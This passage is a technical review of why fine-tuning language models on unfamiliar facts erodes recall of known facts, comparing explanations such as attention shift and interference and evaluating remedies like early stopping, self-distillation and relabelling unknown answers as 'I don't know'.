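| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.90 |

The wording of the questions affected the drop much more than their meaning did. Among questions with the same meaning, the drop was 18.80% with similar wording and 6.65% with different wording. For questions with similar wording but a different meaning, it was 16.61%, and even this small reduction may come from lower overlap in wording.

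The exact sizes of the drops are less certain than their order. Dang and colleagues do not say whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to the baseline. Their accuracies for the tasks behind the first figure, 25.57, give an average drop of 31 points, or 48% relative to the baseline, and neither matches that figure. The last row covers the other reasoning tasks on the same attribute, where their accuracies show no average drop.

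The drop also shrinks by about a quarter between the first two rows, although the wording barely changes. The model had not trained on the reworded versions, so it may have done worse on them even without unknown facts, and so had less accuracy to lose.

All five versions require the model to recall the same kind of fact about a person. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of a question affects how far the harm spreads, but it does not test whether similarity between the facts themselves matters.

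## Competing explanations of the harm

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why a model that learns unknown facts loses answers it could give before.

| Explanation | Which old facts should suffer | What happens to them in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to answer without knowledge | Any, whatever the new facts are about | They stay |
| The model stops attending to the subject's name | Weakly stored facts, in questions like those in training | They stay but count for less |
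| New facts overwrite similar old ones | Facts whose subjects resemble the new subjects | Other associations distort or outweigh them |
| Storage runs out | Any, once the model is nearly full | New facts displace them |

These explanations can all be partly true, but some of them differ in where recall breaks down. Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier work on how a transformer recalls a fact. Suppose the question is "What is Vanessa Angel's occupation?" An early attention layer combines the parts of the name into one internal vector, a list of numbers that stands for the person. Feed-forward layers use this vector to look up what the model has stored about her. A late attention layer then picks out the occupation and moves it to where the answer begins. This last step fails if the model stops attending to names, while the lookup fails if new facts overwrite old ones.

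### A one-layer model that learns to ignore the subject

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal and colleagues work out the attention explanation mathematically for a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Each token t has a fixed vector φ(t), at right angles to every other token's vector. Training changes two matrices. W_V determines what each token contributes to the answer, and W_KQ determines how much attention each token gets.

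A question consists of a subject s and a question token p, which might stand for "what is the occupation of". The model divides its attention between them in shares Att_s and Att_p, which add up to 1. It then scores every possible answer with

Att_s · W_V φ(s) + Att_p · W_V φ(p)

and gives the answer with the highest score. The salience of a fact is the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer a:

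S = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

The question token never occurs in pretraining, so the model has to retrieve the fact from the subject. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a fact's salience is at least proportional to the number of times it appears in pretraining.

The question token favours some answers regardless of the subject, such as "actor" for occupations. If it scores its favourite higher than the correct answer by an amount d, the model answers wrongly whenever

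Att_s · S ≤ Att_p · d

Suppose d is 1 and the subject adds nothing to the score for "actor". The model gives a fact with a salience of 4 until the subject's share of attention falls to 20%, but it stops giving a fact with a salience of 1.5 at 40%. In both cases W_V is unchanged, so the model still stores the fact it fails to give.

Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever token does more to raise the correct answer above the model's current prediction. For a high-salience fact, this is usually the subject. The subject of a low-salience fact contributes little, so the question token may do more, especially if the answer is common. In that case, fine-tuning raises the question token's attention score.

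This affects all subjects, because the question token has the same score in every question about that relation, and the attention shares must add up to 1. If the subject and the question token both have a score of 0, each gets half of the attention. Raising the question token's score by 1 cuts the share of every subject with a score of 0 to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Training on an obscure actor can therefore make the model attend less to the names of famous ones. Training on high-salience facts has the opposite effect, which may be why Ghosal and colleagues found that a random half of a dataset was almost as good for training as the popular half.

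They also trained the one-layer model on their artificial language. During fine-tuning, attention to the subject fell towards 0 and accuracy dropped steeply.

The theory does not explain how harm spreads between relations. Each relation in the model has its own question token, so training on occupations does not change attention in questions about countries. Real questions share words such as "where" and "which", which may let the effect spread. This would fit the finding that harm spreads between questions with shared wording, but the theory does not prove it.

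### Attention measured in real language models

Ghosal and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-7B, using the PopQA questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". After the first few layers, attention to the subject's name was much weaker in the model trained on obscure subjects than in the model trained on popular ones.

This fits the theory, but the comparison is between two fine-tuned models, so we can't tell whether training on obscure subjects lowered attention or training on popular ones raised it. The training data also made it unusually easy to ignore the subject.

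Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on their invented biographies, then measured its attention to the person's name as it began to state the fact. They averaged this attention over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where it is strongest. As they replaced more of the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy and attention to names both declined. Both fell faster when the training data contained no known facts about that attribute. They found the same correlation with real facts from EntityQuestions.

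To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, they trained models with an added penalty for changes in the attention layers' output. Accuracy fell much less, both on the attribute with unknown facts and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to names on the Wikidata questions fell further than it had without the penalty. If less attention to names were the whole cause, accuracy on those questions should have fallen further too.

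Dang and colleagues explain this by noting that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, which the penalty prevents. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, attention to names was 9.21% lower and accuracy was 3.67% lower than in the same model trained without it.

The penalty also restricts more than attention to names. An attention layer's output depends on what it receives from earlier layers, including feed-forward layers, so the penalty may also protect stored facts directly. The penalised models also trained for up to ten epochs, stopping once training accuracy passed 95%, while the ordinary models trained for three. So the experiment supports the view that changes inside the model cause the errors, but it does not isolate attention to names as the cause.

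### The same collapse without attention

Zucchet and colleagues considered the attention explanation for their own results and mostly ruled it out. They fine-tuned their small transformer on facts about 4,000 new people and tracked how it combined the parts of a name, how much attention it paid to the name when predicting an attribute, and how much it paid to the surrounding text. All three changed very little, while the model's recall of facts about the people it had learned earlier fell sharply.

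They then tried to reproduce the collapse in a network without attention. It has one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learns to match each random vector, which stands for a name, with one of 30 values. They trained it on 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Accuracy on the old pairs fell quickly, while the network learned the new pairs more slowly. Mixing old pairs back into the training data reduced the damage, and fine-tuning on old pairs alone did not cause a similar collapse. These results match those from the transformer.

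The toy network shows that this kind of collapse can happen without a change in attention, but attention may still play a part in larger models, where recall takes several steps. Zucchet and colleagues also point out that their attention measurements are only correlational and do not capture what information each token passes on. A model could attend to a name as much as before and still get less useful information from it.

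The two sets of measurements may conflict less than they seem. Zucchet and colleagues compared attention with its level before fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues compared it with attention in a model fine-tuned on known facts, and training on known facts raises attention to names. Part of the drop they measured may therefore come from that rise in the comparison model. The tasks also differ, and learning a question format is more likely to change a model's attention than continuing to train on biographies.

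Other results suggest that the harm in question answering does not require changes to the attention weights either. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, held-out accuracy fell as far as it did in full training. Attention could still have shifted, because the attention layers received different inputs. Recall also collapsed in Palit and colleagues' attention-only transformer, so the collapse does not require feed-forward layers.

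### Invented towns that resemble real ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether new facts interfere mainly with similar old ones. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to say which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Everything else was the same, including the question, the set of real countries used as answers and the training procedure.

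The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when it was trained on a million invented places with name-like labels, but by 0 to 4 points when the labels were identifiers, for any number of them from a thousand to a million.

To see whether the harm grows gradually with similarity, they made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained a model on 10,000 facts from each set.

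| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The similarities in the table come from the last layer, but the order was the same in all but the earliest layers.

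Kaplan and colleagues also paired a million places with invented country names or random country labels. With either type of answer, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the range of new answers strongly affected the early loss of old facts. Much of that loss was temporary, so the two results may apply to different stages of training.

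Internal measurements also point to interference. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the model's vectors for real places drifted in a middle layer, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity to their original position. The drift reached about 5% in the first epoch with either kind of name in the training data. It then stopped when the names were random identifiers, but continued to about 11% when they were name-like.

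### Why similar subjects interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model's facts as an associative memory, which is a matrix W that turns a subject into scores for possible answers. Each subject x has an internal vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a sum with one term for each stored fact:

W = Σ u_answer k_subjectᵀ

The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W k_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

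Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. One training step raises the score of a and lowers the scores of the other answers, mostly those that the model currently thinks likely. It changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Multiplying this change by the key of an old subject h gives the effect on the score of answer y for that subject:

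u_yᵀ ΔW k_h = η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · k_jᵀk_h

The old subject appears only in the last factor, k_jᵀk_h, the overlap between the two keys. If both keys have length 1, this is their cosine similarity. A new fact therefore changes the scores for an old subject in proportion to how similar the two subjects' keys are.

An example shows how this can make the model forget. Suppose the memory holds only the fact that Milan is in Italy, and the vectors for Italy and Greece have length 1 and are at right angles. For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0. We now teach the model that Bergadena, whose vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, is in Greece.

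Before training, Italy leads Greece by 0.7 for Bergadena, only because Bergadena resembles Milan. Suppose training continues until Greece leads by 1 for Bergadena, the same lead Italy had for Milan. The difference between the two scores must then move by 1.7 towards Greece. The difference for Milan moves by 0.7 × 1.7, or 1.19, so Italy's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.19, and the model now puts Milan in Greece.

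If the new place is a random identifier with an overlap of 0.1, the difference has to move by only 1.1. For Milan, it moves by 0.11, and Italy still leads by 0.89.

With many new facts, the changes push towards different answers and partly cancel. The remaining effect acts like random noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(R/n)) )

Here m is the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor, n is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and R is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and each new one. Because g is a decreasing function, forgetting is more likely when the learning rate is higher, there are more new facts, or their subjects are more similar to the old one, and less likely when the lead is larger. A smaller lead could explain why accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones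 in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of names at 10,000 facts, but it can get the order wrong when the number of facts also differs. If the overlap is the similarity in the table, a million random identifiers give an R of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, R cannot exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts that the million identifiers do more harm, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 points for the 10,000 name-like places.

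One possible reason is that a language model's internal vectors are similar to one another whatever they represent, so a similarity of 0.45 may mean very little real overlap. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer, but in the experiment the keys changed and some facts had the same country as their answer. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account, and it is best read that way.

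Sun and colleagues report a related effect, priming, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). According to Dang and colleagues' summary, after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become much more likely even in irrelevant contexts. The associative memory would produce something similar, because learning a fact pushes every subject with an overlapping key towards the new answer.

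### What this means for experiments with made-up facts

The harm that a made-up fact causes depends heavily on how researchers name its subject. An experiment that uses random identifiers could find almost no harm from a million new facts, but that result would not show that a million facts about real towns are safe to teach.

Name-like places seem much better stand-ins for real facts. The 10.3-point loss from 10,000 of them is fairly close to the 15-point loss Kaplan and colleagues saw with 8,000 real Unknown facts. The comparison is rough because the real facts covered four relations and the invented ones only one.

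Invented people can also have names that overlap with each other. Zucchet and colleagues drew first names from a list of 900, so about 71 of the 64,000 people in pretraining share each first name. The new people's names came from the same lists. If similar names cause interference, this may have made the collapse in their experiment worse than it would be with more distinctive names. Nobody has tested this by changing only how distinctive the new people's names are.

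Real unknown facts probably vary just as much in how far their subjects overlap with known ones. The subjects in EntityQuestions are people, places and works with ordinary names, so they are likely to overlap heavily with subjects the model knows. A company that fine-tunes a model on facts about parts with random serial numbers may see much less harm.

### Has the model run out of room?

If storage were the problem, the harm should depend mainly on how much new information the model has to store. Kaplan and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this, because the random identifiers took up space too. Each identifier has eight random characters with 16 possible values each, or 32 bits, and choosing one of about 200 countries adds fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts contain at most about 40 million bits. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 3 billion bits, by Marek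 and colleagues' lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter.

The comparison does not show how much of that capacity was free, since pretraining may already have used most of it. But the model must have had room for the million facts about identifiers, because it learned all of them and lost at most 4 points on real places. Each PaLM 2-S training set has only 6,142 facts, so a lack of space is an unlikely explanation there too.

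Capacity may still matter in models that are nearly full, where Marek and colleagues found more forgetting. This explanation also partly overlaps with interference. In the associative memory, adding facts without adding dimensions increases the noise for every old fact, so running out of room would cause interference.

### Does the model learn to guess?

Kaplan and colleagues also use the invented places to argue against Schulman's explanation that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without knowledge. Name-like places and random identifiers expose the model to the same number of unknown facts, so if this exposure taught a general habit of guessing, both should do similar harm.

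But the model might learn to guess only when a name looks odd. Its training data also contain known facts about real places, so it could learn to recall the country for ordinary names and guess for strings beginning with "Loc_", which would leave its answers about real places unaffected. Nothing reliably distinguishes a made-up name like Bergadena from the name of a real town, so a habit of guessing learned from such names could spread to real places.

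The intermediate names do not rule this out, because each identifier token makes a name both less similar to real cities and easier to recognise as odd. The model's wrong answers would be more informative. If similar facts interfere, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the new towns whose keys are closest to Milan's. If the model is guessing, its errors should not depend on those towns.

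The experiments also test something different from Schulman's conjecture, which is about what a model does when it lacks a fact. They measure what happens to facts the models already had. The models answer every question both before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot become more willing to answer. There is separate evidence of imitation on questions a model cannot answer. According to Dang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way that unfamiliar examples were answered in their fine-tuning data.

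Schulman's explanation could therefore be right about confident answers to unfamiliar questions without explaining why the model loses facts it had. It would explain the lost facts only if the habit of guessing also made the model rely less on what it has stored. Ghosal and colleagues' theory describes one way this could happen, which brings the two explanations closer together.

Some evidence suggests a general change in behaviour. PaLM 2-S also lost accuracy on relations absent from its fine-tuning data, which a habit of guessing would easily explain. Interference would explain it less well, because training the model towards answers like "Greece" should not displace the name of a company's founder. But the loss was smaller than on the training relations, so similarity to the new facts seems to matter as well. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places cannot show how much guessing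 and interference each contribute, because it tested only one relation. Repeating it with questions about founders or authors added to the test set would help.

### Are the old facts erased or only harder to recall?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* classifies each fact by whether a model has encoded it and, if so, whether the model can recall it directly, only after thinking, or not at all. Across 4 million responses from 13 models, larger models were missing fewer facts, and frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts in the test, but recall failures remained common.

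These results come from comparing different models, not from testing one model before and after fine-tuning. They show that models often fail to produce facts they have stored, but not that fine-tuning on unknown facts causes this.

The fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence. With solved examples that included written reasoning, Gong and colleagues raised the accuracy of a model trained on Unknown facts by 14 points. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained a model on half of the old questions, which restored nearly all its answers to the other half. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about one group of people after another with a low learning rate, its performance on earlier groups sometimes improved after the initial drop, without any retraining on those groups.

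Gekhman and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall simple facts. The extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, and the related facts it writes down can help it recall the right one. A model that now puts Milan in Greece might still write that Milan is the capital of Lombardy, which could help it recall that Milan is in Italy. Reasoning may have helped Gong and colleagues' model in the same way.

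If the model has only stopped attending to names, the facts are still in the weights, as in Ghosal and colleagues' theory. Interference is a less clear case. In the example with two towns, the memory still contains the term that links Milan to Italy, but the new fact outweighs it, so whether Milan's fact has been erased depends partly on the definition of "erased". A different prompt might give Milan a slightly different key that overlaps less with Bergadena's, and bring the correct answer back.

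Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that much of the damage has a shared cause. If each old fact had been disturbed separately by the new facts nearest to it, retraining on half of the old facts should have done little for the other half. A change that affects all questions at once, such as a shift in attention or a general pull towards the new answers, would be much easier to reverse. But their model learned its facts from many repetitions of artificial biographies, and real-world facts may be less robust. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the harm they measured may be weaker recall rather than lost knowledge.

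A more direct test would classify the same facts before and after fine-tuning, using the categories from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Facts that the fine-tuned model can still recall after thinking have clearly survived. It would be harder to show that the others are gone, because another prompt or a little retraining might bring them back.

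## Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping works because it ends training before the model has learned most of the unknown facts. In PaLM 2-S, most of the damage came after development accuracy peaked, so Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping at that peak instead of after a fixed number of training steps.

The benefit of early stopping depends on the training data. Compared with training for 50 epochs, it gave accuracy 11.7 percentage points higher when all the training facts were Unknown, 4.2 points higher when half were, and 1.7 points higher with the natural mix of categories. It is also easy to apply, because the developer only needs some held-out questions to test the model on during training and doesn't have to find out which facts the model knows.

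### Where early stopping falls short

Early stopping is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

Early stopping also works less well when the training data cover several tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point, as Gekhman and colleagues point out. Kaplan and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 86.9% after the third epoch. They chose the fourth epoch based on the quality of the model's answers, but by then factual accuracy had fallen to 80.3%.

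Early stopping also cannot make up for a lack of known examples. Even when stopped at its best point, the PaLM 2-S model trained only on Unknown facts scored 6 points lower than the one trained on the natural mix (37.5% against 43.5%), mainly because it did worse on MaybeKnown questions.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* reports a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar training facts, even though the researchers chose the stopping point separately for each training set and used whichever of LoRA and full fine-tuning worked better.

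In some of the biography experiments, the model loses old facts before it learns new ones, so stopping early enough to prevent the loss means stopping before it has learned anything new. The OLMo model that Palit and colleagues trained on invented people had an early peak, but long after that peak it still knew almost none of the new facts.

Dang and colleagues trained for 1, 3, 5 and 20 epochs in their experiment with one wholly unknown attribute. The table shows the percentage drop in accuracy relative to a model trained for the same time on known facts only. The figures for three epochs are averages calculated from their reported accuracies.

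| Epochs | Unknown attribute | Other attributes | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 54 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 53 | 2 | 14 |
| 20 | 49 | 8 | 8 |

The drop on the affected attribute was about the same throughout, so stopping after one epoch instead of twenty would not have prevented it. A better stopping point may exist within the first epoch, but the researchers did not report accuracy that early. The drops on the Wikidata questions varied too much between models to show a trend.

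Early stopping therefore works best when the training set contains plenty of known facts of each type and the developer does not need the model to learn the unknown ones.

### Deleting the unknown examples

Developers can also delete the unknown examples before training. In PaLM 2-S, this prevented most of the drop in accuracy late in training without lowering accuracy at early stopping. Developers can then train for as long as the other tasks require. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers took a similar approach by keeping their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

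The main drawback is the computation needed to find out which examples are unknown. SliCK has the model generate 170 answers per question, or just over a million for a training set of 6,142 examples. The labels apply to only one base model, so a developer who switches to another must relabel the data. Generating fewer answers per question takes less computation but wrongly labels more facts as Unknown.

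Developers can also delete too much. Keeping only HighlyKnown facts would remove the more useful MaybeKnown examples. Even WeaklyKnown examples seem fairly safe in a mixture, since PaLM 2-S lost little accuracy when trained on all three Known categories together.

Deletion also removes examples that could have taught the model to admit that it does not know something.

### Training the model to say "I don't know"

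Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of Known and Unknown facts and replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence. At both points, 61.8% of its answers were correct. Without relabelling, the model answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence.

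The 43.0% accuracy covers the whole test set, while the 61.8% leaves out every question the model declined, many of which it would probably have got wrong. For a fairer comparison, the next table converts the results to outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Training answer for Unknown facts | Measured at | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
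| The true answer | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabelling cut the number of wrong answers by more than half but also reduced the number of correct ones. With early stopping, the relabelled model gave 34.6 fewer wrong answers and 6.7 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. Relabelling is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

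With relabelling, the number of correct answers per 100 questions still fell during long training, but by 1.9 instead of 4.2. The number of wrong answers also fell slightly, so the lost correct answers did not become false statements.

The model also declined more often than it needed to. Since 33% of the test questions are Unknown, at least 8 of the 41 questions it declined at early stopping were about facts the base model could produce at least occasionally. At convergence, at least 11 of the 44 questions it declined were about such facts.

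Gekhman and colleagues suggest that relabelling could be the most promising approach. Their evidence comes from one model and one mixture, and relabelling requires sorting the facts just as deletion does.

### Training only the attention layers

Freezing some of the model's weights lets a developer keep unknown examples in the training set while the model learns almost none of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it learned 1.0% of the Unknown facts and scored 93.1% on held-out known facts, compared with 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

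This protects old facts almost as well as deleting the Unknown examples, which gave 95.8% on held-out facts, and it requires no sorting. It could suit a developer who wants to teach a model a task from documents containing private details that the model should not memorise. However, the model learns the task slightly less well.

The best weights to train depend on the model. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights did not prevent the loss of old facts. To prevent it, Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one matrix in each attention layer, such as the key, value or output matrix. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only the key or only the output matrix worked about as well as training the whole attention layer. A developer would need to test several options on the model they are fine-tuning.

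### Self-distillation

None of the remedies so far lets the model learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried to make this possible with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its outputs drift from those of an earlier copy of itself.

They first trained the model for one epoch on the 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, so that it learned the question format. They saved a frozen copy of this model as the "teacher". The original, now the "student", then continued training on all 16,000 Known and Unknown facts with the loss

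L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the training answer. L_distill compares the student with the teacher on the same training examples, so the method needs no data from pretraining. It is the average over the tokens in a batch of

τ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Here p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the two models give every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student) over those tokens. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. The temperature τ controls how much the comparison focuses on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Setting τ to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

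A model can learn a new answer even though the loss penalises it for departing from the old one. Suppose the training answer is that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy 60%, Spain 30%, other countries 10% and Greece almost nothing. The task loss alone would push Greece towards 100%. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, with Greece at 50%, Italy at 30%, Spain at 15% and the others at 5%. Greece is now the most likely answer, so the model has learned the fact, but it keeps the teacher's ranking of the other countries. At τ = 0.5 the penalty is weaker, and the new answer again ends up with at least half of the probability.

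In the experiment, the student learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts, nearly as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 90.8%, while accuracy in the ordinary run peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Self-distillation still ended 5 points below the 95.8% reached by training on known facts alone.

The benefit of self-distillation was slightly larger for facts the model knew less well. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 58% with self-distillation. The 58% is close to the 60% the model kept when it trained on HighlyKnown facts alone. Self-distillation made almost no difference for WeaklyKnown facts.

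The results depend on when the developer saves the teacher. Using the base model as the teacher gave the worst held-out accuracy and slowed the learning of new facts, probably because the penalty then hindered learning the question format. Saving the teacher after one epoch worked best, and each later save protected old facts less well.

The weight λ sets the balance between old and new facts. With λ at 0.1 or 0.5, the model learned new facts quickly but lost more old ones. With λ at 1.5, it lost fewer old facts but took many more epochs to learn the new ones. Temperatures of 2 or 4 made learning smoother but protected old facts less well than temperatures of 0.5 or 1.

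Self-distillation takes more memory and computation than ordinary fine-tuning because the teacher also has to process every batch. Comparing the models on fewer tokens may reduce this overhead. In a test with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues used only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. The loss of old facts was about 3 points, much as with the full comparison. With 76 random tokens it was about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could therefore save the teacher's top probabilities once and reuse them in every epoch, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

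The main experiment also needed sorted data because the teacher trained only on known facts. The Alpaca test used the raw, unsorted training data.

### Limiting changes to the weights

Penalising changes to the model's weights may seem like a simpler way to do the same thing. Kaplan and colleagues tested four methods that constrain the weights, each at its best setting. The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training.

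| Method | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each update. Another method penalises the squared distance between the current weights and those of a saved copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation also penalises changes, but more heavily for weights that seem important to the old task.

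All four methods protected some old facts, but none beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than about 5 points, while self-distillation beat it by 13. With a much stronger penalty, elastic weight consolidation reached 86.9% on held-out facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The strongest weight decay ruined training.

The test may be unfair to elastic weight consolidation, which normally uses the old training data to estimate how much each weight matters. Kaplan and colleagues did not have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of the known fine-tuning facts. Those facts cover only four relations and may be a poor guide to which weights matter for the rest of the model's knowledge.

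### Ending with known facts

The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, which uses only known facts in the last part of the training data to restore the model's attention to the names in questions.

They tested it in a worst case, where all the earlier training data were unknown facts. Known facts made up the final 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained one model on the same data in random order and another on an equally large set of only known facts.

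With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of the model trained only on known facts, and on the Wikidata questions it was slightly higher. KnownPatch also clearly beat the shuffled version, even with 5% known facts. Since both versions used the same examples, the benefit must come from their order.

The known facts at the end do not have to cover every type of question. When Dang and colleagues left one attribute out of these facts, accuracy on that attribute still improved substantially. As in Zheng and colleagues' retraining experiment, the model seems to have kept many facts that it had stopped giving in its answers.

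Dang and colleagues do not report how many of the new facts the model still knows after the final stage. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use KnownPatch to teach new facts, because training on known facts could make the model forget some of what it has just learned. If it does, the developer might do better to delete the unknown examples before training.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite order, with well-known facts first and obscure ones afterwards, but they did not test it. Self-distillation also starts with known facts, but it then mixes them with unknown ones and adds the penalty, so its success is only weak evidence that the order would work by itself.

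### Undoing weight changes after training

Ye and colleagues tried to repair a model after fine-tuning by resetting some of its weights to their original values. They ranked the weights by relative change,

r = |s − p| / |p|

where p is a weight's value before fine-tuning and s its value afterwards. They then reset the weights with the largest r. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on the location questions after training on 1,920 facts. Each column is a separate model, trained on facts that the base model completed correctly in the given share of samples.

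| Weights reset | 0% | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 10% | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the weights improved all five models. The model trained on facts that the base model never got right gained the most, nearly 10 points. Even after the reset, it scored lower than the model trained on the 25–50% group did without one, so choosing better training data was still more effective.

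Resetting 40% of the weights made two of the five models collapse, and resetting 60% made all five collapse. A developer would have to test several percentages on a development set, but this is quick because it involves no further training.

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the weight updates do not improve the model's knowledge. This is a percentage of the summed relative changes, so weights that started near zero count heavily. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 has a relative change of 1, although it moved 100 times as far. Resetting the weights with large relative changes may therefore undo much less than 90% of the actual movement.

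The experiment is also a weak test of whether the method preserves new facts, because the first model had learned little before the reset. Resetting 20% of its weights lowered its accuracy on its training questions only from 16.6% to 15.2%.

This may also explain why resetting weights helped here while Kaplan and colleagues gained little from penalising weight changes. Their model had learned nearly all of its new facts, so more of its weight changes were probably needed to store them.

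### Choosing between the remedies

For a developer who wants the model to learn new facts, self-distillation has the best evidence. It is the only one of these methods with measurements showing that a model learned most of the new facts and kept most of the old ones.

If the model does not need to learn the new facts, and the developer can tell which examples contain them, deleting those examples best protects the facts the model already knows. Otherwise, early stopping is the easiest method to try, and freezing weights is an option when training has to run longer. The percentages in the table come from different experiments, so they are not directly comparable across all rows.

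| Remedy | Are new facts learned? | Are old facts kept? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Few | Mostly, if the data include enough known facts | Held-out factual questions; may stop other tasks too soon |
| Deleting unknown examples | No | Yes (95.8% on held-out facts) | Sorting the data for each base model |
| Relabelling as "I don't know" | No | Partly; far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones | Sorting the data; some needless refusals |
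| Training only attention layers | Almost none (1.0%) | Yes (93.1%), but not in the larger models | Slightly weaker task learning; finding the right weights to train |
| Self-distillation | Yes (93.4%) | Mostly (90.8%) | Running a second copy of the model during training |
| Weight penalties and LoRA | Yes (91–95%) | Partly (80–83%) | Tuning the settings |
| KnownPatch | Not reported | Mostly, close to training on known facts only | A small set of known facts for the end of training |
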